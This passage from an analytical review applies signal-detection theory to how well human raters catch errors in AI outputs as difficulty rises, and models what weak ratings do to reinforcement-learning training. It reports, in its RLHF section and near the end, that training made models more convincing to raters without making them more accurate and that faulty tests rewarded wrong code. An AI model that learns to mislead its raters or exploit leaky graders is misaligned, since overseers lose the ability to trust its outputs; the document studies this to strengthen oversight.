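A flat rejection rate therefore means that the hit rate must eventually fall, but the cause could be lower sensitivity or greater reluctance to reject outputs. Suppose 20% of easy outputs are wrong, and people reject 90% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.3 and an overall rejection rate of 30%. If 80% of hard outputs are wrong, two different groups could also reject 30% of them. One group still rejects 15% of the correct outputs but only 34% of the wrong ones, so its d′ has dropped to 0.6. The other keeps its d′ of 2.3 but has become so reluctant to reject outputs that it rejects only 0.4% of the correct ones and 37% of the wrong ones. Telling the two apart requires the rate at which people rejected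 correct outputs at each difficulty level, which anyone can calculate from the survey responses that Zhou and colleagues published.

Steepness is harder to recover because the plots pool all the participants and sort the questions into bins of equal size, so the horizontal axis shows rank order rather than distance. Zhou and colleagues calculate steepness for the models, using a measure that equals the maximum slope when success follows a falling logistic curve and is highest when success follows a step function. The same measure would work on the human responses if applied to one rater at a time, with enough answers from each.

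### Planted errors of known size

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) has the only results here that give a steepness. It tests an AI judge, also called EduPanel, that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, all from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten aspects without help. Then they saw the judge's score and reasons for each of the 120 pairs of video and aspect, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The experimenters had moved some of the judge's scores by two points or more. They told the participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

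The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the correct score, and counts an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a flag. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the unaltered scores. That gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72, so they were quite reluctant to flag. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and flagged about 29% of the unaltered scores. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77, which gives a similar d′ of 1.04.

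Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Caught | Logit | d′ if F = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | −0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | −0.36 | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 0.20 | 1.41 |

The logit rises by 1.10 over two points, so the steepness is about 0.55 logits per point. The spread is 2.2/0.55, or about 4 points, which makes the curve gradual. Dividing d′ by the size of the error gives 0.36, 0.35 and 0.35, so sensitivity is almost exactly proportional to error size, and the exponent b from the previous section is about 0.95. There is no sign in these numbers that detection accelerates or drops off between two and four points.

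However, the curve is fitted to three levels, and no easier ones can be added because an error on a five-point scale can't exceed four points. The fitted sigmoid reaches 75% at an error of 5.6 points, which can't occur, so the data don't show where the ceiling is. The estimated spread therefore depends on the ceiling the analyst assumes. Adding a floor at the 10% false-alarm rate reduces the spread to 3.3 points. If the experts would also miss 30% of errors however blatant they were, the spread is about 2.4 points.

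Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the 26 errors were split evenly between the three sizes, each catch rate would come from about 104 judgements, and a 95% interval for the spread would run from about 2.6 to 8.4 points. The true interval is wider because the same twelve experts judged the same few errors. A step is also possible. With the same even split, a curve that stays at 35% for errors of two and three points and jumps to 55% for errors of four points has a log-likelihood only 1.7 units lower than a model with a separate rate for each size. These figures pool all twelve experts, so the same averages could have come from a few who noticed almost everything and others who noticed almost nothing.

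The experts also missed 45% of the four-point errors, in which the judge's score had moved from one end of the scale to the other. When experts scored the same aspect of the same video unaided, their scores had a standard deviation of about one point. If the judge's original scores were right and this scatter is the same everywhere, an expert who objected whenever the judge's score differed from her own by at least two points would catch about 50% of two-point errors, 84% of three-point errors and 98% of four-point errors, and would object to about 5% of the right scores. Her curve would be about three times as steep as the one the experts produced. A plausible explanation is that the judge's score and written reasons persuaded many experts to doubt their own view, in which case the shallow curve would partly reflect deference to the AI.

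Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that an expert could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer, but it also removed the items on which detection would be most likely to collapse. One unplanned error shows what may happen on such items. A video on cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI judge detected the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

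The answer key is another weak point, because one researcher decided the right scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately. But the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 under four other rules for choosing the right score, none of which used the AI's output.

### When training changes the errors

Both studies so far held the source of the errors constant, but model developers keep changing it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People with limited time judged the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong outputs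 that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the text questions and 18 for the programs.

In the terms used here, the hit rate fell by those amounts. The two rises can't show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed, because they were measured only on wrong outputs. They also don't give a curve, since they compare two versions of a model rather than several levels of difficulty. They do support the earlier warning that detection has to be measured again for each new model.

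### Checking with and without an answer of one's own

A rater who already knows the answer has an easy job, because she only needs to compare it with the model's. The clearest data on this come from a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time.

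Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, the teams switched in just over 10% of cases.

In about half of all cases, the teams had no answer or weren't confident in their own. They then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. So the teams rejected both AIs' answers in only 3.7% of cases, while the AI was wrong in about a quarter. Even if every rejection was justified, the teams rejected only about one wrong answer in seven.

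This is the closest these studies come to testing raters both within and beyond their competence, and the result looks much more like all-or-none detection than EduPanel's gradual slope. Average detection could still decline gradually if the share of answers the teams know falls steadily with difficulty, as it does when raters have different thresholds.

The comparison is limited because it sorts questions by whether the team knew the answer, not by an outside scale of difficulty, so it can't show how steeply error detection falls as questions get harder. Gor and colleagues do plot question difficulty, but they measure it by the accuracy of the same players, which is circular in the way described earlier. The teams also had a deadline and earned nothing for a refusal, so adopting a doubtful answer was a sensible bet even when they suspected it was wrong. A rater deciding whether to approve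 a medical summary has different incentives.

The teams could also judge some answers beyond their own knowledge. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, most clearly on the hardest questions. The initial 27% was worse than chance, which can happen when wrong answers look better than right ones. Gor and colleagues found signs of this in the explanations. An explanation that understood the question and reasoned coherently was the best predictor of a right answer, while quotations and similarity to the question's wording best predicted the players' choice. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

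Teams' skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using the AIs. One strong team rejected too many correct suggestions, and a weak one accepted too many wrong ones. If these differences reflect how cautious the teams were, they would flatten a curve averaged across teams, as described earlier.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness among more than 420 online participants. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, and the average participant's accuracy ranged from 79.8% on short factual questions to 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On 191 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's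 suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong.

The unaided results also show why people struggle to catch the model's errors. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, and on 8.9% of all questions the model was wrong and people were right. If the 8.9% refers to majority answers, as the headline accuracies do, people were right on about 29% of the questions the model got wrong and 60% of those it got right, so they did worse on the questions where there were errors to catch. A group that worked out its own answer and flagged every disagreement would also flag about 40% of the model's right answers.

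These results don't give a detection curve, because the participants answered questions instead of flagging outputs, and most of the assistance data come from questions that Xu and colleagues selected for low model confidence. But the material has the range a detection study needs. A flag-or-pass task using the same nine sources would give most raters some items within their competence and some beyond it.

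In a study of self-checking, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. Participants solved four increasingly complex maths problems and could use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on a percentage problem to 81.0% on a right triangle, 66.7% on a probability question and 47.8% on an optimisation problem. These figures measure how accurately participants solved the problems, rather than how well they detected errors.

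The decline looks gradual, but each level of difficulty has only one problem, and the topic changes along with the difficulty. The percentages match 20, 17 and 14 out of 21 people and 11 out of 23, so the last one has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A more basic limit is that the study measured whether people got the answer right, not whether they could catch a wrong one, since nobody showed them a flawed solution. On the most complex problem, about 82% believed that the solution was right and about 68% thought they could prove it, but the questionnaire included those questions only for people who had used ChatGPT. Comparing these beliefs with accuracy may therefore mean comparing different groups.

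### Referees of research-level proofs

At the hard end of the scale, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 referees read the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written which. Each proof had two or three referees, all experts in the relevant field. The referees graded each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

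The organisers gave all the referees the same criterion, which few studies of raters do. A proof with an error needed minor revisions if a competent mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Otherwise it needed major revisions. The organisers also told the referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

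The referees often agreed. On the first problem, they gave identical grades to three of the four proofs and differed by one grade on the fourth. On the third problem, all three referees asked for minor revisions to one system's proof and rejected another's after constructing a counterexample to a key lemma. So experts can find fatal errors in proofs at the research frontier and agree on them. But nobody knows how many errors they missed, because their reports are the only evidence of whether a proof is sound.

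A method that ecologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of how many errors the referees missed. Suppose one referee finds six errors in a set of proofs, another finds five, and three errors are on both lists. The first referee found three of the second's five, or 60%, so if the two worked independently, the first referee's six errors are about 60% of the total. The total is then about ten, and since the referees found eight between them, they missed about two. The estimate is too low if some errors are harder to see than others, because both referees will tend to miss the same ones. The referees' reports are public, so someone could apply this method to the real proofs.

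The time contributors took to solve their problems could also serve as a difficulty scale. Most recorded it, and the times ranged from a few hours for a question in topology to four or five months for one about lattices. Counted as full-time work, that range covers about eight doublings. But every referee was a specialist in the problem's field, so their results would show how detection changes with difficulty only among people well within their competence. Mathematicians from neighbouring fields would have to judge the same proofs to show how it changes for people working outside their specialty.

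Referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them standard or by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. They also flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 proofs. A referee who recognizes this habit knows where to look, which should raise detection, as the uncertainty model predicts. But for a reader who can't tell a standard argument from a false one, the habit hides the error at the step she is least able to check.

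### Which results bear on the shape of the curve

| Study | False-alarm rate known? | Can steepness be read? | Raters pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Not stated by level, but the responses are public | No, the bins show only rank order | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues (EduPanel) | Yes, 10%, one figure for all error sizes | Yes, roughly, from three levels | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | Not from the rises in accepted errors | No, two model versions and no difficulty levels | Yes |
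| Gor and colleagues | Partly, teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of cases where they had been wrong | No, only known against unknown answers | Mostly, with some results by team |
| Xu and colleagues | No, people answered instead of flagging | No | Yes, individual and majority accuracy |
| Hümmer and colleagues | No, nobody checked flawed solutions | No, this is accuracy at solving | Yes |
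| Abouzaid and colleagues | No, there is no key apart from the referees | No | No, but each referee read few proofs |

EduPanel is the only direct evidence for a gradual decline. It measures how detection falls as errors get smaller, but only on material the experts could judge, so it can't show what happens when the material is beyond them. The quiz tournament is the best evidence for a sudden collapse, since the teams resisted most wrong answers when they knew the right one and hardly any when they didn't. But it didn't measure detection across levels of difficulty, and some of the teams' deference was probably strategic. Zhou and colleagues' finding that rejections stay flat implies that hit rates fall on hard material, but the fall could be gradual or sudden. The other four studies provide no reliable evidence about the shape of the decline.

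The two results that bear on this may not conflict. An expert can become gradually less likely to object as a mistake in a score gets smaller, and still have almost no chance of noticing a mistake about a fact she has never learned. Gor and colleagues have released data that could help test this, with every team's first answer, the AI suggestions and the final answer. An analyst would also need players outside the tournament to rate the difficulty of each question. The analyst could then plot how often each team resisted wrong suggestions against question difficulty, and see whether the individual teams' curves are steeper than their average.

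## What steepness would mean for relying on human ratings

No published study establishes how steeply detection falls, but anyone who relies on raters already makes an assumption about it, because they test their raters on material that somebody can check and then use the ratings on harder material. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of the errors at difficulty 2 and never flag a sound output. One has a threshold of 5 and a steepness of 0.73 (spread 3 levels), and the other has a threshold of 3 and a steepness of 2.2 (spread 1 level).

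| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow curve | 95% | 90% | 81% | 68% | 50% |
| Steep curve | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

At difficulty 1, where answer keys are easiest to get, the raters differ by four points. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each rater would have to check about 320 flawed outputs, which would take 43 hours at eight minutes each. At difficulty 4, about ten outputs each would be enough.

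Lapses make the extrapolation even less certain. A curve with a 4% lapse rate, a threshold of 3.5 and a steepness of 1.8 also gives 95% and 90% at the two easiest levels, like the shallow curve, but predicts 28% at difficulty 4 instead of 68%. Collecting more outputs at difficulties 1 and 2 could not distinguish the two curves. To predict how raters will do on harder material, a study therefore needs at least one difficulty level at which they clearly fail.

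### What a rating is worth as a training signal

Developers also use ratings to train models. A rater comparing a right answer with a wrong one prefers the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2). She is equally likely to choose either answer when d′ is zero, but if it falls below zero she chooses the wrong one more often, and training on her choices rewards the error.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when the grader makes mistakes. In the method they analyse, the model writes several answers to a question, the grader gives each a 1 or a 0, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. The result depends on J, the chance that a right answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. A rater rewards a right answer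 unless she raises a false alarm, and rewards a wrong one when she misses the error, so

J = (1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F

If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then in their model p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, the model drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive J slows learning without changing where it ends, and a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many training steps as perfect grading. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

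If flawed and sound outputs have equal spreads of evidence, J has the same sign as d′ wherever the rater puts her cut-off. For an unbiased rater, J is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1:

| d′ | Right answer preferred in a pair | J for single ratings | Training steps, relative to perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no learning |
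| −0.5 | 36% | −0.20 | wrong answers spread |

Caution about flagging errors makes single ratings less useful even when sensitivity stays the same, but comparisons avoid this problem. A rater with a d′ of 1 who flags only 2% of sound outputs has a J of 0.13, so training on her ratings takes about eight times as many steps as training on perfect ones, compared with 2.6 times for an unbiased rater with the same d′.

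The last column probably understates the effect of weak ratings. It describes the average movement, but the model learns from a limited sample of answers, and the random fluctuation this causes stays about the same size as J shrinks. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, the number of sampled answers has to grow with 1/J², which is about 15 times as many answers when d′ falls from 1 to 0.25.

The formula also shows that, even with perfect grading, learning is more than 100 times slower when 99% of the model's answers are wrong than when half are. Ratings on the hardest problems may therefore add little to training even when they are correct.

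### What extra raters can buy

When one rater isn't sensitive enough, an obvious remedy is to ask several. Averaging the confidence ratings that n equally able raters give the same output leaves the difference between flawed and sound outputs at d′. If the raters' noise is independent, averaging also shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√n, so the group's sensitivity is d′√n. Reaching a d′ of 2 takes 4 raters with a d′ of 1, 16 with a d′ of 0.5, or 64 with a d′ of 0.25. At eight minutes each, 64 raters need eight and a half hours in total to judge a single output. Taking a majority vote instead discards their confidence and raises the number from 64 to about 100.

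Adding raters can't help when d′ is zero, and it makes the combined judgment worse when d′ is negative. Sixteen independent raters who each have a d′ of −0.25 have a joint d′ of −1, so together they prefer the wrong answer in 76% of pairs, compared with 57% for a single rater.

Raters who make the same mistakes help each other less. If the evidence of any two raters has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which approaches ρ instead of zero as the group grows. The group's sensitivity is

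d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

and can never exceed d′/√ρ.

| d′ of one rater | 4 raters, ρ = 0 | 16 raters, ρ = 0 | 4 raters, ρ = 0.25 | 16 raters, ρ = 0.25 | Limit, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four independent raters who each have a d′ of 1 reach a joint d′ of 2, but if the raters' evidence correlates at 0.25, no finite number of raters with the same individual d′ can reach it. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general result that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

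Real groups also fall short of the formula. In *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995), eight people read nine gauges on a screen, alone and in groups of up to seven, and decided which of two sources had produced the readings. Group d′ rose with the number of members and fell when the task was harder or when Hays made the members' readings correlate at 0.25. Pairs came fairly close to a statistically ideal group, but larger groups fell further behind it, perhaps because some members left the work to others.

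Combining strong and weak raters can reduce sensitivity. If one rater has a d′ of 2 and another has a d′ of 0.5, averaging their ratings gives a joint d′ of 2.5/√2, or 1.77, which is worse than the better rater alone. Weighting each rating in proportion to the rater's d′ raises the joint d′ only to 2.06. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports the same effect in pairs of people who looked for faint striped patterns. Working together raised their sensitivity when the two were similarly able and lowered it when they weren't. This matters most if individual curves are steep, because at any given difficulty some raters will then be well within their competence and others well beyond it.

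Medicine has long used second readers, with mixed results. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* describes a British lung-screening trial in which four radiologists found 77.5% of nodules alone and 90.8% when a radiographer read the same scans. But their false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per case, so part of the gain came from a looser criterion. The radiologist who already found 89% alone gained almost nothing. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* also found higher hit rates for lung nodules on chest scans, but had too little data to combine the studies statistically.

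### How often people miss the same errors

The ceiling d′/√ρ makes ρ as important as d′, but nobody seems to have measured ρ directly for people checking model outputs. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) briefly showed 45 people 160 images, reduced to their edges, and asked them to sort each into one of 16 categories. People were right 80% of the time. The correlation between two people in whether they got an image right was 0.33. Between the same person's first and second answers to an image, it was only 0.55, so a large part of the noise was not shared between raters and would average out across them.

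The correlation between raters' right and wrong answers understates the correlation between the evidence they rely on, because each answer reduces a graded impression to one of two values. If the evidence follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 between answers at 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of a little over 0.5 between the evidence. At that value, pooling even an unlimited number of raters would raise d′ to only about 1.4 times that of a single rater. Checking a proof differs from glimpsing an image, though, and the evidence used by specialists with different training may be less correlated.

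Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a more optimistic figure for people and estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The data come from tests of whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The number of effective votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), the factor under the square root in the formula for groups, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The estimate implies a φ between 0.08 and 0.16. However, Kohli didn't track individual annotators, and estimated these values by drawing labels at random from each item's totals. The right answer was also whatever most of the 100 people chose, so an error that most people shared counted as correct. The figures therefore leave out the kind of overlap that matters most for raters.

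Language models do worse as extra judges. Kohli's nine models had a φ of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes, and when all nine agreed they were still wrong 9% of the time. A larger panel barely helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 models predict the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four human labels do.

Where no answer key exists, agreement between raters can still cap their accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if raters tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they can't both be right more often than they agree. In a large panel, agreement of 90% caps average accuracy at 95%, and agreement of 60% caps it at 77%. A fall in agreement as the material gets harder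 is a warning because it lowers this cap. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because the raters may all have missed the same error.

### Setting a limit on difficulty

Suppose a team wants its raters to judge only material on which they catch at least 80% of the errors. In the opening example, the highest difficulty that meets this requirement is 3.1 for the shallow curve and 2.4 for the steep one. If the team sets the limit one level too high, the shallow rater catches 66% of the errors at that higher limit, while the steep rater catches 31%.

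A shallow curve also gives the team more time to react. If the material gets harder by one level every six months, a rater with the shallow curve takes a year and a half to fall from 90% detection to 50%, and a rater with the steep curve takes six months. A team that notices the problem only when detection has fallen to 80% has eleven months left before half the errors get through with the shallow curve, and less than four with the steep one.

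Adding raters helps more when the curve is shallow. Four independent raters together reach a d′ of 2 at the difficulty where each has a d′ of 1. If sensitivity falls by half a standard deviation per level, that difficulty is two levels beyond the point where one rater has a d′ of 2. If it falls by two standard deviations per level, the three extra raters extend the range by only half a level. Reading four times as long also doubles d′ if evidence builds up at a steady rate with independent noise. Extra reading time won't help, though, if finding the error requires a theorem the rater has never learned.

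With a steep curve, money is therefore better spent on finding the difficulty at which detection drops. That gives the team a clear limit, below which one rater may be enough and above which they know not to trust her. A shallow curve has no natural limit, so the team has to set one based on how many missed errors it will tolerate.

The team also needs to know whether it is setting a limit for the group or for each rater. In the earlier group, thresholds average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, while each rater's own curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. The group catches 80% of errors at difficulty 3.3, where most raters catch nearly everything but about a fifth catch less than half. A single limit for the group would give some raters work they can't do and keep harder work from others who could do it. Testing each rater near the limit and assigning material accordingly would improve detection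 without hiring anyone.

People may still have a role beyond the limit if they judge only whether a specific claimed error is real. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that other AI models search an answer for errors and back each claim with something checkable, such as a counterexample to a particular lemma. A panel of models votes on the claim, and people decide when the panel is split. In a test on mathematics with eight language models, the models' rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

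This means raters no longer have to find the errors themselves, but the critics' detection rate now limits the hit rate. If critics find 60% of the errors and raters uphold 95% of the valid claims, the system catches 57%. The scheme also assumes that raters never uphold an invalid claim. That assumption isn't safe when a persuasive model wrote the claim, and testing it would require a study of false alarms. As Marro and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that no critic refutes could still be refuted by a critic that hasn't examined it.

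### Objections to a limit

**Tools and training move the limit.** A rater with a proof checker or an AI assistant can judge harder material than she could last year, so a limit measured once will soon be wrong. Marro and colleagues argue that tools ease the problem without removing it, since people still have to understand what a tool does and check that they have given it the right input. The limit therefore depends on both the rater and her tools, and the team should measure it again when either changes. If the steepness has stayed the same, the team only needs to locate the new threshold, which takes far fewer outputs than measuring a whole curve.

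Some tools will also change the steepness, as marking the suspicious step can, and then the team needs to measure a full curve. If all raters use the same tool, those who rely on it will tend to miss whatever it misses. The tool then raises the threshold but also raises ρ, so extra raters add less than before.

**Deployed outputs don't have the same mix of difficulty as test items.** Suppose 1,000 deployed outputs include 700 at difficulty 1, 200 at difficulty 3 and 100 at difficulty 5, and the model gets 2%, 20% and 60% of them wrong, respectively. That makes 114 errors, more than half of them at difficulty 5. A test with equal numbers of errors at each level would give detection rates of 75% for the shallow curve and 50% for the steep one, but the rates in use would be 66% and 30%.

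The team can correct for this by weighting the detection rate at each level by the number of errors expected there. This assumes that the rater keeps the same cut-off, so it is safer to start from d′ and measure the cut-off at the real rate of errors.

A harder problem is that deployed outputs have no difficulty labels. Marro and colleagues point out that such labels mean little for questions beyond human comprehension, because people can't tell a hard question from a badly posed one. The team will have to predict difficulty from something it can see, such as the type of task. If the errors in those predictions have a standard deviation of one level, detection at the 80% limit falls to about 77% for the shallow curve and 69% for the steep one. Setting the limit lower or having experts audit a random sample of deployed outputs would partly compensate.

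**Training a model on the ratings changes the curve.** Suppose that out of every 100 errors a model makes, 90 are of a kind that raters catch 90% of the time and 10 are of a kind that they catch 5% of the time. The raters catch 81.5% overall. If training on their ratings then removes nine tenths of the first kind and none of the second, they catch only 45% of the 19 errors that remain. Their detection rate falls even though they are as good as before at catching each kind of error and the model hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

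If the raters flag 10% of sound outputs, they flag sound answers more often than answers with the hidden kind of error. J for that kind is then −0.05, even though the average J is 0.72. Rad and colleagues' model can't represent this because it uses one error rate for all wrong answers, but the same logic suggests that the hidden errors would spread. Wen and colleagues found that training raised the share of wrong answers people accepted, which fits this account.

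Evidence from automatic graders suggests that such errors exist before training starts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes models trained on programming tasks whose tests sometimes passed wrong answers. Three unrelated types of model produced the same wrong answers before training, and the faulty tests rewarded them. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of the rewarded errors. If people's blind spots are similar, a team could look for them before training by collecting the model's wrong answers that most raters pass, and could correct the ratings there first.

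The team would also have to repeat the measurement during training, not just for each new model. Rad and colleagues note that the grader's error rates may drift as the model changes, so the sign of J predicts the direction of learning only at the time of measurement. The team should stop training if d′ falls at a fixed level of difficulty. They can detect that fall only with an answer key from outside the rating process, because ratings rise as the remaining errors become harder to notice.
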